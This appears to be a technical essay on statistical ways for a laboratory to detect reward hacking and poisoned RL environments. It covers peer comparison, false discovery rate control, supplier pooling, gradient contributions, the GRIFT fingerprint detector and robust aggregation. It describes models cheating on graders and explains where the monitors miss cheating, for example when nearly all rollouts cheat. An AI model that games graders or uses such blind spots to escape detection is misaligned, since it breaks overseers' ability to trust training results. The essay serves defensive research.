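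### Teachers who altered test answers

An unusual gain in test scores can come from good teaching or from cheating. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt tried to tell the two apart in Chicago's public schools, where some teachers and administrators had raised scores by changing pupils' answers or giving pupils the correct ones. Their data covered more than 40,000 classroom-years between 1993 and 2000 and included every pupil's answer to every question.

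They ranked classes on two indicators. The first was high if a class made a large gain one year and a small gain the next, as one would expect if the original gain was fake:

$$\text{SCORE} = (\text{rank of gain})^2 + (1 - \text{rank of next year's gain})^2$$

The second combined four signs of altered answers:

- an improbable block of identical answers
- a high correlation between pupils' answers overall
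- a correlation that was much higher on some questions than on others
- pupils who missed easy questions but got hard ones right

The two indicators were only weakly related across most classes, but the share of classes with unusual score changes rose sharply among those with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt treated this excess as cheating, so they did not have to decide whether any particular class had cheated. They estimated that 1.1 to 2.1% of classes cheated on a given test and 3.4 to 5.6% on at least one of the four tests in a year, depending on the cutoffs.

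The detector missed most moderate cheating. When three consecutive answers were artificially corrected for a quarter of a class, it caught the cheating only 4% of the time. With six answers corrected for half the class, it caught less than 60% of cases. Test scores varied so much from year to year that a class with an otherwise poor result could gain this much from corrected answers without looking unusual. False alarms were rare, though. The detector labelled a simulated good teacher who produced the same six-question improvement for half the class a cheat only 2% of the time.

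The strongest evidence came from a retest of 117 classes in spring 2002, which Jacob and Levitt (2002) describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers*. Staff from the school system's central office gave a different version of the test a few weeks after the original and kept the answer sheets under close guard. The table shows average results in points, where a typical pupil gains about 15 per year:

| Classes | Reading: original gain | Reading: change on retest | Maths: original gain | Maths: change on retest |
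|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| No large gain, suspicious answers | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |

A random group of classes, with the two subjects combined, gained 14.5 points and lost 2.3 on the retest.

The maths results show that a large gain alone is weak evidence of cheating. Two groups had almost the same original gain, but the one with suspicious answers lost three times as much on the retest. The classes in the middle row had ordinary gains, so a search for unusual gains would have missed them. Jacob and Levitt suspected that these teachers were altering answers to hide poor teaching. A broken grader could similarly lift a very hard environment to an ordinary pass rate.

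A laboratory could look for similar patterns in its rollouts. If it has a separate measure of difficulty, it needs only the pass rate for each task to check whether a model passes hard tasks while failing easy ones. It could also search for nearly identical outputs on unrelated tasks, such as the same few lines of code that make any test pass, as the equivalent of identical answers. Grading saved rollouts again with an independently written grader would be the equivalent of a retest.

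Jacob and Levitt's estimate assumes that score changes and suspicious answers are only weakly related in classes without cheating. This assumption may fail for rollouts even in a sound environment, because the model repeats successful methods more often as its reward rises, which could make its outputs more similar. The laboratory would need to measure how strongly output similarity and rising rewards are related in environments it has already checked.

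### Peers compared with change-point detection

Peer comparison can find an environment that was faulty from the first step, if the model learns that environment faster than similar ones. Change-point detection needs a trustworthy forecast to do this. Comparing with peers also cancels much of the effect of events that move every reward curve, as any control set does.

Peer comparison is less sensitive to small changes. In the invented peer group, sound environments differ by a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so a threshold of 3 standard deviations can't reliably detect a fault that adds less than about 11 points, however many rollouts there are. A CUSUM with an accurate baseline can detect much smaller shifts because it compares the environment with its own past.

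A laboratory can combine the approaches by comparing each environment's change in pass rate with its peers' changes, which cancels lasting differences in level. Spiegelhalter and colleagues similarly compared one year's change in rates of MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, across 168 hospital trusts. Even without widening the 95% limits, only 16 trusts fell outside them, compared with about 8 expected by chance. But this comparison also hides any fault that raised the pass rate by the same amount throughout, so the laboratory would still need to compare levels.

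The results of either comparison depend heavily on who chooses the peers and how. If the group is broad, $\tau$ is large and only extreme faults stand out, but a narrow group may have too few peers to estimate the spread, and those peers are more likely to share a grader. A laboratory should choose the peer groups before training starts, because if it tries several groupings after seeing an odd curve, it can probably find one in which the curve looks normal.

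## Thousands of environments, few suppliers: multiple testing and pooling

Suppose a laboratory trains on 5,000 environments and an attacker has poisoned 10 of them. The laboratory compares each environment with its peers, using a test that flags 1% of sound environments and 80% of poisoned ones. On average, it gets 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so about 86% of the alarms are false.

Hospital ratings have a milder form of this problem. Spiegelhalter and colleagues cite HealthGrades, a US service that gives hospitals one star or five stars if their results fall outside the central 90% of what is expected. Chance alone would put 5% of hospitals in each group, and HealthGrades reported 10 to 15% in each, so between a third and a half of the hospitals it singled out were probably false positives.

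### Limiting false alarms across many tests

The strictest approach limits the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of raising even one false alarm. The simplest way, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. An environment's p-value is the chance that a sound environment would score at least as high. To keep the family-wise error rate at 5% over 5,000 tests, the laboratory can flag only environments with p-values below 0.00001. If scores are normally distributed, this raises the threshold from 2.3 to 4.3 standard deviations. The test then catches only 14% of the poisoned environments, or one or two of the 10.

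A laboratory that can afford some wasted reviews may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For $N$ tests and a target rate $q$:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $P_{(1)} \le \dots \le P_{(N)}$.
2. Find the largest $i$ for which $P_{(i)} \le iq/N$.
3. Flag the environments with the $i$ smallest p-values.

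With 5,000 environments and a target false discovery rate of 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.00002 for the smallest p-value, 0.00004 for the next, and so on. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.000004, 0.000045, 0.000058, 0.000071 and 0.00019, and the fourth is the last to meet its limit, which is 0.00008. The procedure then flags the first four environments, including the second, even though its p-value is above its own limit. Bonferroni would flag only the first. The procedure is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence.

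In the example with 10 poisoned environments, a false discovery rate target of 10% would find two or three of them on average, with a false alarm about one time in four. A 50% target would flag about 11 environments, of which about five would be poisoned. Finding that many attacks would be well worth the time reviewers spent reading rollouts from all 11, even with half the flags being false alarms.

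### Testing again at every step

These guarantees apply to a single set of tests run at a time fixed in advance. A laboratory monitoring a training run tests after every step and reacts when an alarm goes off, which creates many more opportunities for false alarms.

Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to CUSUM charts. At each step, the p-value is the chance that a fault-free stream's chart would be at least as high as the observed one. Their charts keep running after an alarm because they had hospitals in mind, which can't close every time a chart crosses its threshold. This means the charts can also show when a problem ends. In their example, a fault lasts from step 20 to step 60 and the chart signals from step 33 to step 66. A laboratory could use such a chart to check whether a repair to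 a grader has worked.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas's method limits the false discovery rate at each fixed step. They tested it on 100 simulated streams that never changed, with a target of 5%. The chance of a false alarm was about 5% at steps 100, 200 and 400, but 91% of the runs had raised at least one false alarm by step 400.

A detector with a finite average run length eventually raises a false alarm, so no adjustment can fully remove this problem. If no environment has changed, every environment flagged at the first alarm is a false discovery, and the false discovery rate at that alarm is 100%.

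Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore let the permitted error grow with the length of monitoring. Their criterion, error over patience, requires

$$\frac{\text{false discovery rate at } \tau}{\mathbb{E}[\tau]} \le \alpha$$

for every stopping rule $\tau$ with a finite expected duration. If a run lasts at most $H$ steps and the laboratory wants a false discovery rate of at most $q$ whenever it chooses to act, it can set $\alpha = q/H$.

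To meet this criterion, they give each of the $K$ streams an e-detector, the running measure of evidence with weak assumptions described earlier. At each step they sort the values from largest to smallest and find the largest $r$ for which

$$M_{(r)} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha r}$$

The procedure then flags the top $r$ streams. As in the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, strong evidence in several streams lowers the threshold for the others. With 5,000 environments, a run of 10,400 steps and a 10% target, an environment needs a value of 520 million to be flagged alone, but 52 million if ten qualify together.

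### The price in delay

The delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold, so these enormous numbers cost less than one might expect. Here are approximate delays in steps for likelihood-based detectors, again with 64 independent rollouts per step:

| Shift in pass rate | One environment, run length 10,000 | 5,000 environments, one changed | 5,000 environments, 50 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
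| 30% to 40% | 6.4 | 14 | 11 |
| 30% to 33% | 68 | 149 | 120 |

Monitoring all 5,000 environments roughly doubles the delay compared with monitoring one. For a large jump, that is two extra steps.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared several rules in simulations with 100 independent streams, some of which shifted by half a standard deviation at step 101. One rule, from *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025), divides each detector's value by the number of steps so far, which limits the false discovery rate at every fixed step.

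| Rule | Chance of any false alarm in 400 steps if nothing changes | Steps to identify 80% of 10 changed streams | Steps to identify 80% of 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors, no adjustment for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Lee and colleagues | 6% | 77 | 68 |
| E-detectors with Benjamini–Hochberg | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| E-detectors with Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |

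The separate detectors are fast but almost certain to raise a false alarm. The rule from Lee and colleagues looks like the best compromise, though its guarantee doesn't apply if a laboratory acts at the first alarm. Its threshold also rises during the run, so late changes take longer to detect. Halme and Koivunen describe the same drawback in older methods that limit the false discovery rate indefinitely.

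A stricter version from Dandapanthula and Ramdas gives less weight to later starting points, which keeps the false discovery rate below the target at any stopping time, with no allowance for patience. With one possible set of weights, 5,000 environments and a 10% target, the shift from 30% to 33% would take about 115 steps to detect if it began at step 10, and about 207 if it began at step 5,000. This version could suit a laboratory that expects models to find easy cheats early.

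Bayesian rules can be even faster, but only if the laboratory can say in advance how often changes happen. One rule in the simulations assumed that half the streams would eventually change. When half did, 4% of its first discoveries were false on average, but when none changed, it raised a false alarm in 95% of runs. Nobody has a reliable prior for deliberate poisoning, so Bayesian rules are a poor choice for detecting it.

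### What the guarantees assume about dependence

Gandy and Lau's proof requires independent streams. Environments in one training run are not independent, because every update changes the model that attempts all of them.

The rules from Lee and colleagues and from Dandapanthula and Ramdas allow dependence between streams and over time. In one simulation with heavy-tailed data and a correlation of 0.5 between streams, false discovery rates stayed well below the 5% target. Lee and colleagues also let streams enter and leave, as environments do when a laboratory adds new ones or retires those the model has mastered. They kept 100 streams active by replacing each flagged stream with a new one. With a 5% target, their basic rule was far too cautious, and its false discovery rate never exceeded 0.5%. A version that uses positive dependence had a rate of 4.5% and reduced the total time that changes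 went undetected by 43%.

Methods that allow dependence still need a correct baseline. Lee and colleagues assume that the distributions before and after the change are known. Dandapanthula and Ramdas don't require this, but each detector must remain valid given the past data from all the streams. A shared disturbance that lasts one step can meet this condition, but a software fix that permanently raises every pass rate doesn't, unless the baseline accounts for it.

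A laboratory may also care more about the quality of the environments it keeps than about the accuracy of its alarms. Chen and Li (2019), in *Compound Sequential Change-point Detection in Parallel Data Streams*, study a similar problem with exam questions, some of which leak to future candidates. They limit the expected share of leaked questions among those still in use, and keep as many questions as possible within that limit. This approach fits accidental faults well. For poisoning, the limit would have to be extremely low. Ten poisoned environments among 5,000 are only 0.2% of the total, so a laboratory that accepted 1% could leave all of them in.

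### Pooling environments by supplier

Identifying which streams have changed takes more evidence than establishing that something in a group has changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas measured the difference with 50 streams, setting every rule to an average run length of about 1,000. When 25 streams shifted by 0.4 standard deviations, their rule took 27 steps to raise an alarm, while a rule that adds up the CUSUMs of all the streams took 8. When only five streams shifted, their rule took 44 steps and the summed rule took 37.

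A supplier is a natural group to pool, because a careless or malicious supplier may affect many environments slightly. Let $z_i$ be the standardised score of environment $i$, meaning the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds its peers. If a supplier has $n$ environments and any two of their scores have correlation $\rho$ when the supplier is sound, the pooled score is

$$Z = \frac{\sum_i z_i}{\sqrt{n\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}}$$

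Suppose a supplier has 50 environments and a fault raises every score by half a standard deviation. Each environment has only a 0.6% chance of exceeding a threshold of 3, so probably none of them will. But if the scores are independent, the expected pooled score is $0.5 \times \sqrt{50} = 3.5$. In a laboratory with 40 suppliers, the Bonferroni threshold for a 5% family-wise error rate is 3.0, so this supplier would probably trigger an alarm.

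With a correlation of 0.05, the expected pooled score falls to 1.9. Among 40 sound suppliers, about one would score that high by chance. Adding environments helps little, because as $n$ grows the pooled score approaches $0.5/\sqrt{\rho}$, which is 2.2 here. The 50-environment supplier would reach an expected score of 3 only if the correlation were below about 0.008.

Correlations of this size can easily arise in sound environments. A supplier's environments may share task writers, templates or grader code. The comparison can also create correlation. If the laboratory compares all 50 environments with the average of the same 25 peers, any error in that average affects all 50 scores, which gives a correlation of about 0.04 even if the environments have nothing else in common. Using different peers for different environments would reduce this correlation.

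### Shrinking small suppliers towards the average

Correlation between scores from the same supplier is equivalent to suppliers having different true average scores. If scores have a total variance of 1 and a within-supplier correlation of 0.05, the true averages of sound suppliers have a variance of 0.05, and the scores of environments within a supplier have a variance of 0.95.

Jones and Spiegelhalter (2011), in *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*, describe a model with this structure. The observed average $y_i$ of supplier $i$ varies around its true average $\theta_i$ with sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the true averages vary around the overall average $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$. The best estimate of the supplier's true average is

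$$\hat\theta_i = w_i y_i + (1-w_i)\mu, \qquad w_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}$$

For a small supplier, $\sigma_i^2$ is large and $w_i$ is small, so the model shrinks the estimate strongly towards $\mu$. This stops small suppliers from dominating both ends of a ranking by chance. A supplier's outlier score is the same widened score as in a funnel plot, $(y_i-\mu)/\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\tau^2}$.

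Here are three suppliers whose environments all score 0.5 standard deviations above their peers on average, with $\mu = 0$ and $\tau^2 = 0.05$:

| Environments | Weight on the supplier's own data | Shrunken estimate | Score assuming independence | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 0.10 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 72% | 0.36 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 96% | 0.48 | 11.2 | 2.2 |

A test that assumes independence would treat the largest supplier as an extreme outlier, but the hierarchical model puts it at the high end of the normal range.

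Jones and Spiegelhalter warn against flagging a provider just because it is very probably above average, a common misuse of such models. Suppose the supplier with 500 environments has an average score of 0.1. The model gives a 99% probability that its true average is above the overall average, but its outlier score is only 0.4. Half of all sound suppliers are above average, and a large supplier has enough data to show that it is one of them.

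They suggest choosing the measure according to the purpose. A laboratory should use the outlier score to find suppliers outside the normal range. It could decide which suppliers to inspect first by using the probability that a supplier's true average exceeds a preset limit, such as 0.5.

Market concentration makes both calculations harder. If one supplier provides 40% of the environments and a fault raises all its scores by 0.5, the overall average rises by 0.2 and the supplier appears only 0.3 above it. Comparing the supplier with an average that excludes its own environments avoids this. Having few suppliers also makes $\tau$ harder to estimate. The typical error is at least 11% with 40 suppliers and about 40% with four. Jones and Spiegelhalter advise allowing for this uncertainty when there are few providers.

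### One bad environment among many sound ones

Pooling works badly if a supplier has one bad environment and 49 sound ones. Even a shift of 4 standard deviations in the bad environment raises the pooled score by only 0.57. A test based on the supplier's highest score does much better. The following table gives the chance of an alarm for a supplier with 50 independent scores, when each test has a 5% false-alarm rate:

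| Fault | Pooled score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 environments shifted by 0.5 | 97% | 21% |
| One environment shifted by 4 | 14% | 83% |

The laboratory won't know which pattern to expect, but it can run both tests. With 40 suppliers and two tests per supplier, Bonferroni thresholds of about 3.2 for the pooled score and 4.2 for the highest score keep the family-wise error rate at 5%. Halme and Koivunen found a similar contrast when they spread a change of fixed total strength over 1, 25, 50 or all 100 simulated streams. Methods designed for sparse changes were fastest when one stream changed, and a method that pools weak information across streams became more competitive as more streams changed. Halme and Koivunen also suggest running both kinds of method in parallel, though the theory for combining them is still undeveloped.

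Between these extremes, a modest number of environments may each have a fault too weak to identify. Higher criticism is a test for this case. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, trace it to a story by the statistician John Tukey about a young scientist who runs 250 tests and is excited to find 11 significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising:

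$$HC_\alpha = \sqrt{N}\ \frac{(\text{share of tests significant at level } \alpha) - \alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

In the story this is −0.43, so the results as a whole give no evidence of an effect. Donoho and Jin calculate the score at many levels and take the highest, because nobody knows beforehand which level will show the excess most clearly. If they leave out p-values below $1/N$, which behave erratically, the threshold for 5,000 tests at a 5% false-alarm rate is 3.22. An earlier paper, *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004), proves that the test succeeds wherever the likelihood ratio test does, without requiring the analyst to know how rare or strong the effects are.

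Suppose 100 of 5,000 environments have faults that raise their scores by 2 standard deviations. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 10% target would identify about four of them. But about 86 environments would be significant at the 1% level, compared with the 50 expected by chance. This excess alone gives a higher-criticism score of 5.1. The laboratory would know that something was wrong with the collection, but not which environments were faulty.

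This conclusion depends on getting the spread of sound environments almost exactly right. If all 5,000 environments are sound but their scores have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, about 86 will also be significant at the 1% level. Genetic studies have the same problem, which Donoho and Jin handle by rescaling the scores using their observed mean and standard deviation. In the example with 100 faulty environments, rescaling would cut the higher criticism score at the 1% level from 5.1 to 2.4, because the faults themselves widen the spread. Higher criticism is therefore much riskier for reward curves than the maximum, which needs only the far tail to be roughly right and identifies a specific environment to inspect.

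### Suppliers that specialise

A supplier's average score may be high because of the kind of tasks it sells. A software company that builds environments around its own product may supply nearly all of a laboratory's tasks for that product, and the model may learn such tasks quickly. Suppose an environment's score is the sum of a supplier effect, a domain effect and noise. If a supplier works in only one domain and is the only supplier in it, adding 0.5 to the supplier effect and subtracting 0.5 from the domain effect leaves every predicted score unchanged, so no amount of data from those environments can separate the two effects.

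Medical statisticians have a related problem, because hospitals differ both in quality of care and in ways that adjusting for patients' risks doesn't capture. *Accounting for total variation and robustness in profiling health care providers* (2019) simulates cases in which incomplete risk adjustment accounts for 0, 50, 75 or 100% of the variation between providers, and quality of care accounts for the rest. The outlier score of the supplier with 50 environments depends on a similar split. The score is 1.9 if all the normal variation between suppliers is harmless, but it should be 2.4 if half is harmless and the rest reflects bad graders, and 3.6 if none is harmless. The reward log doesn't contain enough information to choose between these scores.

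A supplier's fault is easier to distinguish from a domain effect when several suppliers cover the same domain. If a supplier of browser tasks also sells coding tasks, the laboratory can compare that supplier's coding tasks with those of other suppliers. Where no overlap exists, the laboratory could commission 50 similar tasks from a second supplier, which would cost roughly $10,000 to $100,000 at the prices reported to Epoch AI. If the fault were the only difference between the two suppliers, a shift of half a standard deviation would be 2.5 standard errors. But two sound suppliers also differ from each other, and with the correlation of 0.05 from the earlier example, the same shift would be only 1.3 standard errors. A second supplier can therefore rule out a large domain effect, but the laboratory needs several suppliers in the same domain to show that a modest difference is abnormal.

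## Measuring what each environment contributes to the model update

An environment changes a model only through its gradient contribution, the part of an update that comes from its rollouts. Two environments with identical reward curves can contribute very different amounts and push the model in different directions.

### Splitting an update by environment

The gradient is a list with one number for each of the model's weights, and it gives the direction in which training will move them. For a batch of $N$ rollouts it is a sum over rollouts, so it is also a sum over environments:

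$$g = \sum_e g_e, \qquad g_e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in e} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$, and the other factor is the direction of weight change that makes its output $y_i$ more likely on task $x_i$. The formula omits the terms that limit how far an update can move the model. The optimizer also rescales each weight's gradient using past gradients from all environments, so the split by environment is exact for the gradient but approximate for the change in the weights.

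Three statistics seem worth recording:

- The norm $\lVert g_e \rVert$ is the length of the environment's contribution.
- The cosine with the rest of the batch is $\dfrac{g_e \cdot (g-g_e)}{\lVert g_e\rVert\,\lVert g-g_e\rVert}$. It is 1 if the environment pushes the same way as the others, 0 if the directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.
- The share of the update over steps 1 to $T$ is $\dfrac{\sum_t g_{e,t}\cdot g_t}{\sum_t \lVert g_t\rVert^2}$. The shares of all environments add up to 1, and an environment that pulls against the others can have a negative share.

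Differences in norm strongly affect the shares. If three environments' contributions to the update are at right angles to one another and have norms of 1, 1 and 4, their shares are 6%, 6% and 89%.

### Contributions peak at middling pass rates

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for the contribution of one task. If $k$ of its $G$ rollouts pass, then under group relative policy optimisation

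$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average direction that makes the passing rollouts more likely, and $\bar s_-$ is the same for the failing ones. The multiplier $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It appears because each pass has an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each failure has $-k/(G\sigma)$. Adding these up over the group and dividing by $G$ leaves a factor of $k(G-k)/(G^2\sigma)$, which equals $\sigma$.

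The multiplier is zero when all the rollouts pass or all fail, so the task then contributes nothing. It is largest, at 0.5, when half the rollouts pass. For groups of 16, its average depends on the true pass rate as follows:

| Pass rate | Chance that all 16 rollouts get the same reward | Average multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 72% | 0.07 |
| 10% or 90% | 19% | 0.26 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.3% | 0.44 |
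| 50% | Below 0.01% | 0.48 |

When the model improves from 2% to 50% on a sound task, the task's multiplier therefore rises about sevenfold, then falls again as the model masters the task. So an alarm for large contributions would tend to go off when the model was learning well.

Groups that contribute nothing are common. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to 215,608 maths problems for which another model's pass rates were available. About 44% of groups of 8 would produce no gradient, as would about 32% of groups of 16.

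A task also contributes nothing to the update once the model cheats successfully on every rollout, even though the grader is still broken. The damage happens while the cheat is spreading, so an environment's share of the update over a long stretch of training measures its influence better than its current norm does.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a rare success gets a large weight whatever the rollout contains. A reviewer investigating a sudden change should therefore start with the rollouts that were rare successes.

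The multiplier requires only the pass counts, so a laboratory can calculate it from the reward log without computing any gradients. Dividing a task's norm by $\sigma$ leaves the length of $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$, which is not available from the reward log and measures how much the passing rollouts differ from the failing ones in their effect on the weights.

### Sound tasks with large or contrary gradients

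Pass rates explain only some of the variation in gradient norms. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on mixtures of ordinary tasks, sampling each task equally often. In a mixture of programming, number puzzles, maths and financial questions, the squared gradient norm for programming was up to 15 times that for maths. In a mixture of three maths datasets, simple arithmetic had a squared norm up to 33 times that of the others. If the other two had equal norms and all three gradients were at right angles, arithmetic would account for 94% of the update's squared norm.

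The model did not learn more from the tasks with these large gradients. Programming had one of the smallest increases in reward in its mixture, and arithmetic had the smallest in the second half of its run. Wu and colleagues could not explain the differences in gradient norm between tasks by reward, advantage or text length. Within one task, however, the norm tended to rise and fall with the average size of the advantages. An environment's past norms are therefore a much better baseline than the batch average.

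The cosine has a similar problem, because updates from sound environments often point in unrelated directions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on maths, science, logic and programming. The total weight changes had an average cosine of about 0.00001 between tasks, compared with about 0.00003 typically for two random directions in a space of 1.5 billion dimensions.

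The proposed explanation is that the advantages in a group add up to zero, so any direction shared by all of a task's rollouts cancels out. Only the differences between rollouts remain, and these have little in common across tasks. When the same model learned by imitating example answers, where nothing cancels, the cosines were at least 0.1 in absolute value. A poisoned environment with a cosine near zero would look normal by this measure.

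Negative cosines are also common. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked a running average of the gradient direction for each of six domains in *Transferability for General Reasoning*. The cosines between domains stayed within about 0.15 of zero, but those for maths and programming were negative with nearly every other domain and most negative with each other. They think this is because the model had already seen so much maths and code before reinforcement learning. A monitor that flagged the domains with the most negative cosines would have flagged these two first.

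*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports similar gradient conflicts between chat and maths, which vary a lot across the network. The format of a task can also affect these conflicts. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) compares text-only and multimodal versions of the same environments. Training on all the environments together, instead of one at a time, reduced performance by 1.3% with the text versions and 10.7% with the multimodal versions, where the gradients also conflicted more.

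### The cost of separate gradients

Training software normally adds up the gradients of all rollouts and keeps only the total. Storing a separate gradient for each environment would take too much memory. At four bytes per number, one gradient for a model with 7 billion weights takes 28 gigabytes, so 1,000 environments would need 28 terabytes.

Random projection shrinks each gradient from billions of numbers to a few thousand by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix, which approximately preserves the angles between gradients. Storing 4,096 numbers for each of 5,000 environments takes about 80 megabytes. The projection adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, to the cosine between two gradients. That is small enough to measure the cosines of around 0.1 that Yang and colleagues found, but much too large to measure the tiny ones in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

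Low-rank adapters reduce the work at an earlier stage. An adapter is a pair of thin matrices added alongside one of the model's large weight matrices, and the software computes gradients only for the thin matrices. A rank-32 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 1/64 as many numbers as the matrix itself.

Yang and colleagues projected only the gradients of the model's last four layers, which added 1.06 seconds (0.9%) to a 115-second training step. But each of their batches came from a single domain, so they never had to separate a mixed gradient. If each projection took the same time, projecting a separate gradient for each of 50 environments in a batch would add 53 seconds, nearly half the length of a step. Better software could probably reduce this, because most of the 1.06 seconds was spent on moving data and bookkeeping.

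A laboratory could save more compute by calculating separate gradients only at every twentieth step, or only for environments that another detector had already flagged.

### Fingerprints of single rollouts

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, used gradients to detect cheating directly. Their detector, GRIFT, dates from April 2026 and works as follows:

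1. Take a task and the model's response, and compute the gradient that would make the response more likely. The reward plays no part in this, so the result is not the rollout's contribution to the reinforcement learning update.
2. Compute the gradient only for adapters in the five layers that change the model's internal representation most.
3. Project it to 1,024 numbers and scale it to length 1. The result is the fingerprint.
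4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
5. Read the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster to decide which cluster contains the cheating. In the experiments, a language model did the reading.
6. Score every other response by its relative distance from the two centres.

The experiments covered two kinds of cheating. In maths and programming, the prompt contained a disguised hint that gave the answer. Wang and colleagues identified this cheating by replacing the hint with a wrong one and checking whether the model still got the right answer. In multiple-choice logic questions, the model could guess the answer without valid reasoning, so they had a stronger model judge the reasoning.

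They compared GRIFT with a language model that read the written reasoning, and with TRACE, a method that cuts the reasoning short at various points to see how early the model can already give the rewarded answer. The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found, and is 1 for a perfect detector:

| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Language model reading the reasoning |
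|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | About 0.8 | About 0.6 | About 0.4 |
| Programming | About 0.8 | About 0.6 | About 0.1 |
| Maths, early in training | 0.67 to 0.77 | At most 0.53 | At most 0.43 |

The language models that read the reasoning were not the strongest available, so stronger ones might narrow the gap. GRIFT also benefits from 16 labelled examples per cluster, which the other two methods don't use.

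In these experiments, the direction of the gradient helped distinguish cheating responses from honest ones, but its norm did not. In maths at step 5, the norm averaged 0.23 for cheating responses and 0.24 for honest ones, with a standard deviation of more than 0.1 in each group.

GRIFT's score on maths fell to 0.16 at step 20, by which time the model was cheating in over 90% of responses. The clustering method tends to produce groups of similar size, so it works badly when nearly all the responses are of one kind. This is a serious weakness for finding broken environments, because a model may cheat on almost every rollout in the worst environments.

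GRIFT classifies rollouts, and Wang and colleagues did not test it on environments or suppliers. A laboratory could use it to estimate the share of cheating rollouts in each environment and then compare suppliers. Clustering all the rollouts together would probably fail, because the two clusters might separate maths from programming instead of cheating from honest rollouts. Clustering each environment separately would avoid this, but with 5,000 environments someone would have to label 160,000 responses. The method also divides a sound environment's rollouts into two clusters, although neither contains much cheating.

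### Robust averaging with hostile workers

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in distributed learning, where many computers, called workers, each calculate a gradient from their own data and send it to a central server. Some workers, called Byzantine workers, may be broken or hostile and send arbitrary values. A robust aggregation rule combines the gradients in a way that limits the damage these workers can do. In reinforcement learning, the training software corresponds to the server, and each environment or supplier corresponds to a worker.

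Plain averaging gives no protection. If a hostile worker knows the other gradients $V_1, \dots, V_{n-1}$ and wants the average to be $U$, it can send $nU - \sum_{i<n} V_i$. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that any weighted sum in which every worker has some weight fails in this way, and proposed a rule called Krum. With $n$ workers, of which at most $f$ are hostile, Krum gives each gradient the score

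$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{N}(i)$ contains the $n-f-2$ gradients closest to $V_i$. The server uses the gradient with the lowest score and ignores the rest. A hostile gradient can win only if it is close to many others, most of which are honest.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the workers' proposed changes to each weight. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the largest and smallest changes and averages the rest. Suppose five workers propose changing a weight by −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 5. The ordinary mean is 1, but the median is 0, and the trimmed mean is about 0.03 if it discards one number at each end.

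The theorems behind these rules make strong assumptions:

| Rule | Honest workers | Hostile workers | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Independent estimates of the same gradient | Fewer than $(n-2)/2$ | Noise small compared with the gradient |
| Coordinate-wise median | Data from the same distribution | Fewer than half | Limited variance and skewness |
| Trimmed mean | Data from the same distribution | No more than the share trimmed at each end | No very heavy tails |

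Krum's noise condition is especially strict. With 50 workers, 5 of them hostile, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the typical error in an honest gradient to be less than 8% of the gradient's length. The error bounds for the other two rules get worse as the number of weights grows, as *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) notes, and language models have billions of weights.

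### Environments are meant to differ

Unlike a participant in distributed learning, a supplier can't send an arbitrary gradient, because the laboratory computes the gradient itself from the model's own rollouts. The supplier controls only the tasks, the software and the rewards, and group normalisation limits the weight of each rollout.

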